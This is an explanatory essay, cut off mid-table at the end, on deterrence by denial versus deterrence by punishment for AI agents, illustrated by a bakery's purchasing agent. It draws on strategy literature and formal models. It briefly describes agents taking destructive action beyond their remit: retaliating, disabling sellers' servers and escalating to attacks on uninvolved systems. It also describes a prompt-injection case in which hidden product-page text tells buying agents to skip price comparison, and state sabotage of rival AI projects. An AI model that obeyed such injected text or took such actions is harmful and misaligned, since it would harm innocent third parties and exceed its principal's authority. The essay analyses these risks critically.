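# Deterrence by denial versus deterrence by punishment for AI agents

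## What is the difference between deterring by denial and deterring by punishment?

Deterrence means getting another party not to do something by changing what it expects to gain or lose. A shopkeeper can deter thieves by bolting the till to the counter, which makes theft likely to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. A shopkeeper known for hunting thieves down also deters them, even though the till is no harder to take, because they expect a separate loss afterwards. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. They worked out the difference during the Cold War, when they wanted to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

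People who build AI agents now face the same choice. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps on someone's behalf, such as buying, negotiating or running software. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. For example, a chain of bakeries might have an agent that buys its flour, packaging and oven parts by finding sellers, haggling with their agents, placing orders and paying invoices. An attacker here means any party, human or AI, that tries to gain at the agent's expense. A seller's agent could invoice for 200 sacks and ship 170. It could hide text in a product page, invisible to a human reader, that instructs buying software to skip the price comparison. Or it could demand a "priority fee" and threaten to flood the bakery's order system with junk if the fee does not arrive. The bakery's agent could discourage these attacks by being hard to cheat, dangerous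 to cheat, or both.

### Snyder's distinction

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished the two methods in a 1959 Princeton research monograph. Snyder (1961), *Deterrence and Defense*, included the distinction in a wider framework for national security policy. Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, credits him with being the first to observe it. In Torsvoll's account, Snyder's deterrence by punishment means threatening an opponent with unacceptably high damage in response to an unwanted act, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent that its objective is out of reach or that its chances are poor. For example, a state might place conventional forces where they make its territory hard to conquer.

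Snyder's terms fitted NATO's situation in the Cold War. Yamashita, a colonel writing on air power strategy, explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that NATO's ground forces were much weaker than the Soviet Union's, so the alliance relied on the American threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, Europeans began to doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. In Snyder's terms, troops in Germany deterred by denial and strategic bombers by punishment. Yamashita still reads the two terms as roughly "conventional" and "nuclear", though he allows that modern non-nuclear arms might also be used to punish.

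That shortcut doesn't help with software, which has no equivalent of the bomber, and it was never exact for armies either. Snyder wrote in 1959 that nobody could make an "absolutely sharp distinction" between the two functions. A tank division that blocks an invasion, for example, also kills many invaders. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence think tank, goes further and says that this pair of terms, along with several others, has often confused strategists as much as it has helped them, because conflict runs along a continuum and the United States needs credible threats at every point on it.

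The complaint has some merit for someone planning a national arsenal, since the same budget buys forces that can both deny and punish. Someone designing an agent, however, must decide which standing tendencies to give it. The bakery's agent could count every delivery and have no tendency to harm sellers who cheat, or it could never count and always retaliate. A punitive disposition is a standing tendency to harm those who have wronged the agent, even when doing so no longer benefits it. Designers need to distinguish denial from punishment even to ask whether an agent should have one.

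### Defence, and making someone act

Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defence. In the passage Yamashita quotes, deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Snyder uses "defence" for what a state does to limit its own losses and risks when deterrence has failed. Torsvoll points out that a country can have either without the other. It may be able to repel an invasion but not to devastate the invader's homeland, or it may have the missiles to do that but almost no army.

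Deterrence by denial overlaps with defence. When the bakery's agent counts 170 sacks in an order of 200 and pays for only 170, it defends the bakery. The count protects the bakery even if no seller knows about it, but it works as deterrence only when a seller's agent expects it and therefore ships all 200.

Snyder's criterion for balancing the two aims, as Torsvoll reports it, makes the practical difference visible. A state should choose the forces that minimise the sum of its expected losses and its spending on readiness:

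P × L + R

If P is the probability of an attack, L the loss if one comes, and R the cost of being ready, the expected total cost is P × L + R. In an invented example, the bakery faces a one-in-ten chance of a short delivery that would cost it £2,000, an expected loss of £200. Counting sacks costs £30, halves the chance of an attempt and cuts the loss from an attempt to £400, so the total is 0.05 × 400 + 30, or £50. An equally persuasive threat to retaliate that is free to make also halves the chance, but the loss stays at £2,000, so the total is £100. Good denial lowers both P and L, while a threat of punishment can lower only P. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023) make the same observation about states in *Beyond deterrence*, that the forces that support denial remain useful for fighting if deterrence fails. The threat would have the lower total if counting were expensive enough or sellers were clever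 enough to beat it.

Deterrence also differs from compellence, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for forcing somebody to do something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling located the difference in timing and in who has to move first. A deterrer sets the stage and waits for the opponent to decide whether anything happens, while a compeller has to start something that stops only when the opponent gives way, and has to set a deadline. "I pay only for what arrives" is a deterrent policy, while "Every invoice of yours stays unpaid until you lower your price" is a compellent one. The distinction is less clear when the unwanted behaviour has already begun, because, as Schelling noted, getting someone to stop resembles compellence in some ways. The seller's agent that demands a priority fee is trying to compel the bakery's agent through extortion,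 which means demanding something by threatening a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause.

### Two tests

Since weapons are a poor guide, we have to sort responses by what they do. One way is to ask whether a response works by spoiling the attack or by adding a separate loss, which we can call the spoiling test. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, defines the terms this way. Denial makes the attacker think the act is more likely to fail, as when a state arms a threatened ally. Punishment threatens a loss separate from the act, so that the attacker ends up worse off even if the act succeeds, as when a state threatens sanctions against an invader.

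Denial can happen after an attack, so timing doesn't reliably separate it from punishment. If the seller's junk orders corrupt the bakery's records and the agent restores them from last night's backup, the agent acts after the attack but still stops it from succeeding. Zilincik and Sweijs, writing about armies and cyberattacks, likewise count reducing an attack's effects after it has landed as a form of denial. Gallagher, in *State of Deterrence by Denial*, contrasts denial, which blocks, degrades or delays aggression in something close to real time, with threats to respond after the fact. That is a fair rule of thumb for tanks crossing a border, but it would exclude restoring from a backup, one of the most common software defences.

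The other test is whether the response would still serve the agent and its principal if nobody ever learned of it. It rests on Schelling's point, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly"; apart from sport or revenge, its only purpose is to influence what somebody does. His example was the American threat to destroy Soviet society after a surprise attack. Killing a hundred million people would do immense damage but would not stop the attack. A lock still keeps intruders out when nobody knows about it, whereas secret retaliation only adds damage. An agent that would retaliate even in secret has a punitive disposition.

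Neither test is enough alone. Suppose the agent, cheated of £900, secretly takes £5,000 from the seller's account. The theft passes the secrecy test because the bakery gains even if nobody finds out, but it fails the spoiling test because £4,100 of the seller's loss has nothing to do with undoing the fraud. The spoiling test, however, gives little indication of whether an agent has any reason of its own to act, which matters a lot to whoever has to build that tendency into it.

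| Response by the bakery's agent | Spoils the attack, or adds a loss? | Useful if nobody learned of it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking: ignores hidden instructions, pays only for sacks counted | Spoils it | Yes | Denial |
| Restoring from backup | Spoils it, after the event | Yes | Denial |
| Refusing a demand for a fee | Spoils it | Usually; no, if the threatened harm follows and costs more than the fee | Denial |
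| Withdrawal: stops ordering from the cheat | Leaves the past fraud alone; the cheat loses future trade | Yes, if more cheating was likely | Contested |
| Reporting to the marketplace or the police | Depends on what the authority does | Yes, if the report stops the cheat or brings a refund | Mixed |
| Recovering losses, up to the amount taken | Spoils it | Yes | Denial |
| Disabling the attacker's tools | Spoils further attacks; may add a loss | Yes, while attacks continue | Contested |
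| Counter-attacking, such as crashing the seller's web shop | Adds a loss | No | Punishment |

Refusal and reporting are two of the less tidy rows. Refusal belongs with denial because it always frustrates the demand. But if the seller's agent then does flood the order system, the bakery may have lost more by refusing than the fee would have cost, and the refusal is worthwhile only for its effect on later extortionists. Reporting is mixed because the agent leaves the choice of response to somebody else, and in this row "nobody" has to mean nobody except the authority. Schelling noticed that jail can also serve either purpose. A prison meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by how many it holds, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds by how few it has to hold. A marketplace that suspends a cheating seller may have either aim, or both.

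### Why withdrawal and disabling are contested

Withdrawal means ending or reducing cooperation with a party that has cheated, without inflicting any further harm. It counts as punishment on the spoiling test, because the cheat keeps what it made from the fraud and loses something separate, the future trade it would have had. It still looks like the mildest thing an agent can do. The bakery owes no seller its next order, and it protects itself from another short delivery when it stops buying from a cheat.

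The size of the loss depends on who is withdrawing. A mill with four hundred customers can easily absorb the loss of one bakery chain, but a mill that sells nine-tenths of its flour to that chain may close. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes how President Truman used this kind of pressure in June 1945, when French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and the message worked. Schelling called this "nonhostile" pressure and discussed it alongside blockades and landlords who turn off a tenant's water. Truman was only withholding further aid, and nobody fired a shot, but he was clearly compelling an ally to retreat.

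The secrecy test helps separate self-protection from punishment. If the bakery's agent stops buying because it expects to be cheated again, it would stop even if nobody would know. But if the mill has since changed its management, accepts payment on delivery and still offers the best price, refusing to buy hurts the bakery too, and makes sense only as a lesson to the mill or to others who are watching. Organising a boycott goes further, because it deprives the mill of other buyers' trade, which was never the agent's to withhold. Withdrawal can therefore become punishment by degrees, but an agent that withdraws only as far as it needs to protect itself is not punishing.

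Disabling the attacker's tools raises a different problem, because it can do more than stop the attack. If the seller's agent is sending junk orders from a server, the bakery's agent can stop them by disabling that server. Zilincik and Sweijs would count this as denial. They call it "capability elimination", and their examples include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon Israel and the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear facilities. But the server may also run the seller's payroll, or may belong to a third party whose machine the seller has hijacked. Disabling it then causes a loss beyond the failed attack, and the people who bear that loss may have done nothing wrong.

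Zilincik and Sweijs count the Bush administration's preventive attack on Saddam Hussein as denial, because its stated purpose was to stop him from developing weapons of mass destruction. That grouping is reasonable for classifying military strategies by what they frustrate, but it would be alarming as a rule for AI agents. An agent with permission to use any form of denial could break into a seller's systems before the seller had done anything wrong. Schelling thought that the difference between brute force and coercion lay as often in the intent as in the instrument, but a builder can hardly rely on intent when the instrument is an intrusion into somebody else's computers. Blocking and restoring stay within the agent's own systems and disabling does not, which matters more in practice than whether an action is called denial.

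### A threat that crosses the line

A threat can begin as denial and end as punishment, as a proposal for governments to deter one another's AI projects shows. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Each state, chiefly the United States and China, would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked likely to upset the balance of power. The responses would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI.

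MIRI's essay identifies where that ladder crosses from denial to punishment. The lower rungs, such as corrupting a rival's training run, are denial of the contested kind that disables tools, because they make the project itself less likely to succeed. They also pass the secrecy test, since a fault can delay a rival that never traces it. The top of the ladder, an attack on assets unrelated to AI, is punishment because it imposes a loss but leaves the AI project intact.

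MIRI expects states to be pushed up the escalation ladder because it thinks the lower rungs are weak. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good version. Stuxnet likely affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware is spread across sites, makers and operators, any of whom can cut the power when something goes wrong. Missiles and drones would also struggle to hit all the hardware, and they are impossible to hide. In the tabletop exercises that the essay draws on, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world is unlikely to give up over a delay, so a credible deterrer has to threaten something worse.

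The need for monitoring can also turn denial into punishment. Hendrycks has suggested, as a red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that such a project would take months to produce results and that a rival could detect and disrupt it. MIRI answers that by then it may be too late, that progress towards the line comes in small steps, none of which clearly crosses it, and that models can gain abilities after training that even their developers did not foresee. Rivals would therefore need inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on a line that states can monitor only once the threat has worked. To avoid this problem, a state would have to threaten broader assets until the other side allows inspections. In Schelling's terms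 that is compellence, backed by punishment, and MIRI itself describes it as a kind of blackmail.

MIRI is not a neutral judge, because it wants governments to stop frontier AI development much earlier, by controlling advanced chips and large concentrations of computing power, and a finding that later sabotage will fail supports that proposal. It acknowledges that its war games are a limited sample, and that a cautious government might drop a project that sabotage would probably ruin, even if the calculated odds favoured going ahead. None of this changes the classification. If sabotage does turn out to be reliable, the threat can stay at the lower levels of escalation. Even then, it means striking at another country's laboratories before they have harmed anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are open to carefully crafted deterrence, but in *Against racing to AGI* they count preventive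 war over AI among the catastrophic risks.

The bakery's agent could be drawn to escalate in the same way on a small scale. If filtering the junk orders only slows the flood, and knocking out one server only moves it to another, the next step up is to attack the seller's web shop, which never sent any junk orders.

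## When does each kind of deterrence stop an attacker?

An attacker that weighs gains against losses will try something only if it expects to come out ahead. Suppose a seller's agent is deciding whether to send the bakery chain a false invoice. The attempt is worth making when

pG − c − qK > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G the prize, c the cost of trying, q the chance of punishment and K the size of the penalty. Denial lowers p or G, or raises c. Punishment raises q or K. All five are the attacker's own estimates. Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives a simpler version, which compares the expected cost of retaliation with the expected benefit of attacking. It omits c, so it can't account for attacks that nobody tries because they are too much trouble.

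Suppose the false invoice is worth £100, costs £10 to prepare and has an even chance of getting through. If the seller's agent fears no punishment, it expects to make 0.5 × 100 − 10, or £40. Denial alone can remove that profit by cutting the chance of success, p, to 0.10, where the expected prize only just covers the cost of trying. It can also do so by shrinking the prize to £20, perhaps by paying new sellers in small instalments, or by raising the cost of trying to £50. Punishment alone has to bring the expected penalty, qK, up to £40. If the seller's agent puts the chance of punishment at one in four, the penalty must be £160, which is more than the invoice was worth. If the bakery combines the two and its checks cut p to 0.2, the expected profit before punishment falls to £10, and a £40 penalty is enough at the same chance of punishment.

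| Chance that the invoice gets through (p) | Expected profit before punishment | Penalty needed if q = 0.25 | Penalty needed if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £40 | £160 | £800 |
| 0.2 | £10 | £40 | £200 |
| 0.1 | £0 | none | none |

These are break-even figures, so anything slightly stronger deters. The last column shows how quickly the required penalty grows when punishment is unlikely. The penalty is limited by what the attacker has to lose, so a seller's agent that trades through a throwaway account with £50 in it cannot lose £800. Denial gets harder as the prize grows. If the invoice were worth £1,000, the checks would have to stop 99 in every 100 attempts rather than nine in ten. They would also have to be nearly perfect if trying cost almost nothing and the seller's agent could try again.

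### Why an attacker may not believe a threat

The inequality treats q as fixed, but q depends on what the bakery will decide to do later. Once the false invoice has gone through and the money is out of reach, retaliating would cost the bakery £20 in time and legal risk and would not recover the £100. A bakery that cares only about money will therefore not retaliate. A seller's agent that works this out beforehand sets q at zero, so its expected profit is £40 whether the threatened penalty is £160 or £1,600.

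Credibility is the degree to which others believe that somebody would carry out a threat or promise. Europeans doubted the credibility of the American nuclear guarantee, and Snyder counted this problem among the drawbacks of punishment, as Nakao reports in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019). A threat to fight can lack credibility just as a threat to bomb can. In a model by the political scientist Slantchev and a co-author, both sides want to settle a war as soon as possible, so neither can credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack. The expected war is therefore shorter and less damaging, and mutual deterrence fails.

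A threat is believable if the punisher will have a reason to carry it out. Reputation can provide that reason. If the bakery deals with two hundred sellers who will all hear what happened, spending £20 on retaliation may prevent more than £20 of later fraud, in which case retaliating is in the bakery's own interest. Reputation doesn't help against a seller whom nobody else is watching, or in the last deal before the bakery closes down.

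Commitment can also make a threat of punishment credible. It is an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a stated policy even when it would later prefer not to. For example, sellers might leave a deposit with the marketplace that they automatically lose if a delivery falls short. States have done something similar through pre-delegation, in which political leaders authorise commanders to retaliate without asking first.

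The remaining way to make the threat credible is to give the agent a desire for revenge. Such an agent values hurting the cheat, so it retaliates despite the £20, and a seller that knows this will believe the threat. Whether anyone should build AI agents with this trait is a separate question.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a deterrent threat also has to contain reassurance, because an adversary that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to behave. She thinks that delegating decisions to AI agents could make threats more credible if states can signal that they have done so. But delegation could also destroy the reassurance if nobody can call the agents off, or if the adversary isn't sure that anybody can. Similarly, a seller might worry that an automatic penalty would apply even if an honest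 delivery was lost in the post.

Denial mostly avoids the problem of convincing an attacker that the defender will follow through. If a seller delivers 170 sacks instead of 200, the bakery's agent saves money by paying for only 170, so the seller has little reason to doubt that it will. A filter that rejects false invoices is already running before an attack begins, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether to respond. Zilincik and Sweijs add that denial is easier to signal, because a state can show its defences in exercises and demonstrations but can't easily show that it would be willing to hurt somebody later.

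An attacker can still doubt that the defences work. In *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence*, Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson describe the usual view that denial suffers from doubts about capability and punishment from doubts about willingness. They argue that reducing doubts about capability can increase doubts about willingness. A leader who is unwilling to retaliate can deter only by building up defences, so enemies may take heavy spending on defences as a sign of weak resolve. When the defences might not work, the spending can leave the country less safe. The argument applies to defenders who also rely on a threat of punishment. An agent that never meant to punish loses little when sellers conclude that it won't, but if they also doubt its checks, it has no other way to deter them.

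### Paying always, or paying when deterrence fails

The bakery pays for its defences on every delivery, including the honest ones, but pays for punishment only when it catches a seller cheating. Suppose the chain takes 1,000 deliveries a year. Checking each one at £3 costs £3,000. If retaliating costs £200 a time, and the threat deters all but four sellers, of whom the bakery catches one, punishment costs £200 that year. If every seller believed the threat, none would cheat and the bakery would spend nothing on retaliation.

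That is the best case for punishment, and it needs several things to go right. The bakery still loses whatever the four frauds took. If sellers don't believe the threat, they will keep testing it, and the bakery will have to pay £200 each time or let the threat lapse. Some failures may be unavoidable. In Yared (2010), a model of repeated dealings between an aggressive country and a non-aggressive one, wars have to happen now and then because war is the punishment for past failures to bargain peacefully. The defender also needs the ability to punish before anyone attacks. A state must buy missiles in peacetime, and somebody must acquire and secure the tools and access an agent needs to crash a seller's web shop.

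Nakao's model starts from this last point. A defender has a fixed budget of military capacity, Q, and before any war divides it between denial forces and punishment forces. An aggressor sees the division and decides whether to fight. The defender wants only to avoid war and doesn't know exactly how much the aggressor values peace, so its best division is the one that makes fighting look worst. Nakao writes D for the defender's denial forces, P for its punishment forces and E can stand for the aggressor's own fighting forces. The defender's chance of winning a war is

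Dᴬ / (Dᴬ + Eᴬ), with A greater than 1

The exponent A gives the stronger side a disproportionate advantage, so a small army defending against a large one has almost no chance, and its first few tanks add almost nothing. Further tanks then help a great deal until the defender is likely to win, after which more tanks add little. For punishment, Nakao instead assumes that each added unit harms the aggressor by the same amount, because even a few terrorists can do great harm to civilians.

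In Nakao's numerical example the aggressor gains 5 by winning and loses 5 by being beaten, each unit of punishment costs it 2, its own forces are 2 and A is 3. Its expected payoff from fighting is then 5 minus ten times the defender's chance of winning, minus 2P. Putting different budgets into that formula gives these payoffs:

| Defender's budget (Q) | Aggressor's payoff if all goes to denial | If all goes to punishment | Best division |
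|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | All punishment |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | All denial |
| 4 | −3.9 | −3.0 | 2.86 denial, 1.14 punishment (−4.7) |

With a budget below 1.51, the defender should only punish. Between 1.51 and 2.86 it should only deny, and above 2.86 it should put the surplus into punishment. Nakao matches these ranges, in order, to North Korea and terrorist groups; Germany, Italy and Japan; and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. These examples illustrate the pattern but don't test it, since alliances, history and law also explain why Germany has no nuclear weapons. In an extension where the defender also cares how a war would turn out, the same pattern appears with thresholds of 0.98 and 2.44.

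Two of Nakao's assumptions matter a great deal for an AI agent. The first is that the aggressor suffers a loss of 5 when it is defeated, so denial hurts it as well as blocking the attack. A seller's agent may lose almost nothing when its false invoice is rejected. If the loss from defeat is zero and the other figures stay the same, punishment is the better use of any budget. The second assumption is that retaliation is automatic, which sets q to 1. If the aggressor expects retaliation only one time in four, each unit of punishment is worth 0.5 instead of 2, and denial alone is again the best choice for budgets between about 0.9 and 3.7, even with no loss from defeat. So the model supports neither method in general. Threats would be most useful to a weak agent facing a much stronger attacker, but that agent also has the most trouble making them believable.

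### Punishing without knowing who did it

To punish an attacker, the defender must first identify it. If the bakery punishes every cheat it identifies but identifies only one in four, q is 0.25. A filter that rejects false invoices works the same whoever sent them, and Zilincik and Sweijs count this independence from attribution (working out who was responsible) among the main advantages of denial. Attackers can also deliberately make attribution harder. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2020), in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, study a defender who decides whether to retaliate based on an unreliable signal that the attacker may be able to disrupt. Disruption always hurts the defender, but it helps the attacker only if the defender thinks the attacker probably cannot disrupt the signal, presumably because a defender who expects disruption treats a blank signal as suspicious.

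Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that strategists exaggerate the problem of attribution. An attacker that uses a cyberattack to force a change in behaviour has to reveal what change it wants, and therefore something it values. The victim can threaten that interest without knowing who the attacker is. In his example, an unknown NATO member attacks Russia, which could retaliate against interests that all the members share, hurting the attacker along with the rest.

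He admits that this may hit innocent states and civilians, and that better defences can remove the need for retaliation. The argument is also limited to coercion, because a thief who takes £100 reveals only that it wants money. Even with coercion, the bakery could blame the wrong party. An anonymous message might threaten to flood the order system unless the bakery switches to a certain mill. That mill would gain from the switch, but it may know nothing about the message, which a rival could have sent to get the mill into trouble.

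*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who must decide whether and whom to punish without being certain who attacked. There are several potential attackers, and at most one at a time gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and may retaliate against anyone. Retaliation lowers its target's payoff by 1. The defender gains y, which is between 0 and 1, from hitting the guilty party and loses 1 − y from hitting an innocent one.

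In the model, the defender gets a benefit, y, from punishing the real culprit. This benefit might come from stopping an attack in progress, from reputation or from a "taste for vengeance". The model therefore assumes away the credibility problem, because the defender would always punish a culprit it was sure of. The defender retaliates when its confidence in somebody's guilt exceeds 1 − y, so if y is one quarter, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

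It can go wrong in three ways, and Baliga and colleagues give a case of each:

- A false alarm, where nobody attacked. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the party's own Michigan branch had hired to run a test.
- A detection failure. Iranian engineers put the damage from Stuxnet down to faulty parts, incompetence or local sabotage for more than a year.
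- A misidentification. In 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for intrusions into its computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

These mistakes lower q and also put innocent sellers at risk of punishment. The threat of punishment deters an attacker only to the extent that attacking raises its risk of being punished. If the bakery punishes a guilty seller a quarter of the time but also punishes that seller a tenth of the time when it has done nothing, attacking raises the risk by only 0.15. In the invoice example, the penalty would then have to be about £267 instead of £160. A defender that punishes too readily weakens its own threat, because sellers that may be punished anyway have less to gain by staying honest.

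The model's main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. Suppose an alert fits two mills equally well and both cheat equally often. Leaving aside false alarms, the bakery's agent gives each mill a 50 per cent chance of being responsible. If the first mill starts cheating three times as often, its probability rises to 75 per cent and the second's falls to 25. The second mill now faces less risk, so it cheats more. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. They cite the 2018 Winter Olympics, when Russian military intelligence, according to American officials, attacked the opening ceremony through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a likely suspect. They also find that an attacker is easier to hide behind if it is aggressive or if its own attacks are easy to detect and identify,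 because evidence pointing to it is then more convincing.

Investigators can improve their evidence and still weaken deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks when the extra ones are easy to attribute. But detecting more attacks that look like someone else's can backfire. In one example, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. It improves its detection until it never misses an Israeli attack, but many Israeli attacks now look Saudi. Unsure who is responsible, Iran stops retaliating against either country, and both attack at every opportunity. Before the improvement, Israel attacked four times in five and Saudi Arabia half the time.

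The other kind of backfire comes from strictly better information. For example, a single attacker's gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least half sure. At first, an alert follows three-quarters of attacks and a quarter of quiet periods, and the attacker strikes a quarter of the time. Then the defender learns to recognise a snippet of code that proves guilt and finds it in a quarter of attacks. That is too rare to deter by itself, since the expected loss from a one-in-four risk of retaliation is smaller than the gain from attacking. But an alert without the snippet is now weaker evidence, because a real attack might have shown the snippet. Attacks must therefore be more frequent before such an alert makes the defender half sure, and the attacker now strikes a third of the time.

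Committing to a retaliation policy in advance partly solves this problem. A defender that decides after the attack considers only whether it has the right culprit, and ignores the attacks that a habit of retaliating would have prevented. A defender that commits in advance retaliates more often after at least some signals, and no attacker attacks more than before. But it may do best to retaliate less often after vague alerts, because once strong evidence brings near-certain punishment, attacks become rare and a vague alert is more likely to be a false alarm. It also gains more from targeting attackers it can deter than from targeting the most aggressive ones. Those it can deter are the ones whose attacks are easy to trace or who are close to changing their minds.

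Giving an agent a range of mild penalties for doubtful cases can weaken deterrence in the model. A defender with a mild option will be tempted to use it instead of a harsh one whenever the evidence is uncertain, and attackers know this. Adding a harsher option always improves deterrence in the model. But the model leaves out a good deal that matters in practice, as Baliga and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss nuclear replies to cyberattacks. Attackers in the model also never strike back at a defender that has wrongly punished them. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if everybody could both attack and retaliate, one mistake might set off a chain of them.

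The model represents denial as better security that reduces attackers' gains. The hiding effect then helps the defender. If the bakery's checks make false invoices unprofitable for the mill that used to send most of them, the bakery has less reason to blame that mill for an alert, and the other mills can no longer hide behind it. They have more to fear from punishment even though the bakery's punishment policy has not changed.

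## What does the human record show about denial and punishment?

Deterrence is hard to measure because a deterred act never happens. If no seller sends the bakery a false invoice, the bakery's checks may have deterred dishonest sellers, or all the sellers may have been honest. The same problem affects the evidence on states and criminals, though much less when a change in the law or an experimenter decides who gets the protection.

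### Crises between states

Most strategists who have compared denial and punishment consider denial more reliable. Snyder argued in 1959 that forces in or near a threatened area are the surest sign that a defender values it.

Much of the statistical support comes from the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who studied crises in which one state tried to protect another from an attack that looked imminent. *What Makes Deterrence Work* (Huth and Russett, 1984) covers 54 such crises between 1900 and 1980. Deterrence succeeded more often when the local military balance favoured the defender and when the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting. A formal alliance made no consistent difference, and neither did the overall strategic balance, which includes the forces a defender would use to punish. Huth (1988) examined 58 cases and found that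 defenders did better when they could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory, and when they answered the other side's moves in kind, whether firm or conciliatory.

Troops on the spot can deter by both denial and punishment, so a finding that the local balance matters more than the overall balance wouldn't show that denial works better. Snyder thought that American troops in Europe, though too weak to stop a full Soviet attack, helped to deter one because they ruled out a quick land grab and made an American nuclear reply more likely. The local balance alone also doesn't determine whether a state attacks. The Soviet Union could have seized Norway at almost any time in the Cold War and never tried, while Japan attacked the much stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders believed that the alternative was national ruin.

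A bigger weakness is that crises are a biased sample, since a state that is easily deterred never starts one. Suppose ten rivals consider attacking a well-defended state. Nine drop the idea, and the tenth is so determined that it attacks anyway. Ten others consider attacking a poorly defended state. Six provoke a crisis, and of those, three back down and three attack. A historian who counts only crises will conclude that deterrence failed every time for the well-defended state and half the time for the other. In fact, the strong defences stopped nine rivals in ten and the weak ones seven in ten.

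Fearon (2002) uses this effect to explain a long dispute over Huth and Russett's data. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein had excluded many of the cases because the threats in them were not very credible. Deterrence failed more often in the cases that remained. Fearon points out that we should expect this if states think ahead, because a challenger that provokes a crisis despite a credible threat must be unusually determined. He also used the 58 cases to test a model of his own in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, where he wrote that he knew of no data better structured for the purpose.

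The same filter could hide the effect of punishment. If fear of nuclear retaliation stopped most challengers from starting a crisis, the strategic balance would seem not to matter in the crises that did occur. The data are therefore fair evidence that local defences help once a crisis has begun, but much weaker evidence that they deter more than threats do in ordinary times.

Denial may also be beyond a defender's means. In *Six Reasons the Pentagon Should Retire Deterrence by Denial*, an opinion piece for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Patt and Clark write that the Pentagon's own war games suggest the United States probably couldn't completely block an invasion of Taiwan. Completely blocking an invasion is a higher standard than Huth's, whose defenders only had to prevent a quick victory.

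### Criminals and car thieves

Criminologists have many more cases to work with. Since the Enlightenment philosopher Cesare Beccaria, they have distinguished the certainty of punishment from its severity. Nagin reports in *Deterrence* that considerable evidence favours certainty over severity as a deterrent, and adds that the certainty of being caught is what deters. People therefore don't seem to follow the seller's calculation, which multiplies certainty (q) by severity (K) and so implies that doubling the chance of a penalty deters exactly as much as doubling its size.

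*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's (NIJ) summary of Nagin's 2013 research review, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". According to NIJ, this is partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes, so longer sentences can't deter them. Prison may also make reoffending more likely. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded that research on the death penalty cannot show whether it raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect on them.

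None of this shows that denial beats punishment, because Nagin is comparing two components of punishment. But catching someone often serves both denial and punishment. When police arrest a burglar inside the house, they stop the theft and also send him to court. The bakery's count of flour sacks is similar, since it also shows which seller to blame.

Car theft provides a much cleaner measurement of denial. An engine immobiliser blocks a car's circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the car by hot-wiring it. It doesn't hurt the thief or help anyone find him. A European directive adopted in 1995 required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, treated this as a natural experiment. Researchers usually can't easily tell whether a lock works, because the people who buy locks differ from those who don't.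 Here, whether a car had the device depended mainly on when it was built. Van Ours and Vollaard used Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 to compare theft rates for 24 models, allowing for each car's model, age and year of manufacture.

Van Ours and Vollaard report that cars with the device had a 72 per cent lower risk of theft. Part of that gap arose because thieves had turned to older cars. After allowing for this, they put the net reduction at 46 per cent and conclude that thefts shifted to older cars offset a little under a third of the drop.

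Those percentages need correcting because they are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the theft rate. A coefficient of −0.72 means a fall of about 51 per cent, which matches the raw figures of about 3.9 thefts a year per 1,000 cars without the device and 1.9 per 1,000 with it.

| Effect of immobilisers | As reported | Converted to a true percentage |
|---|---|---|
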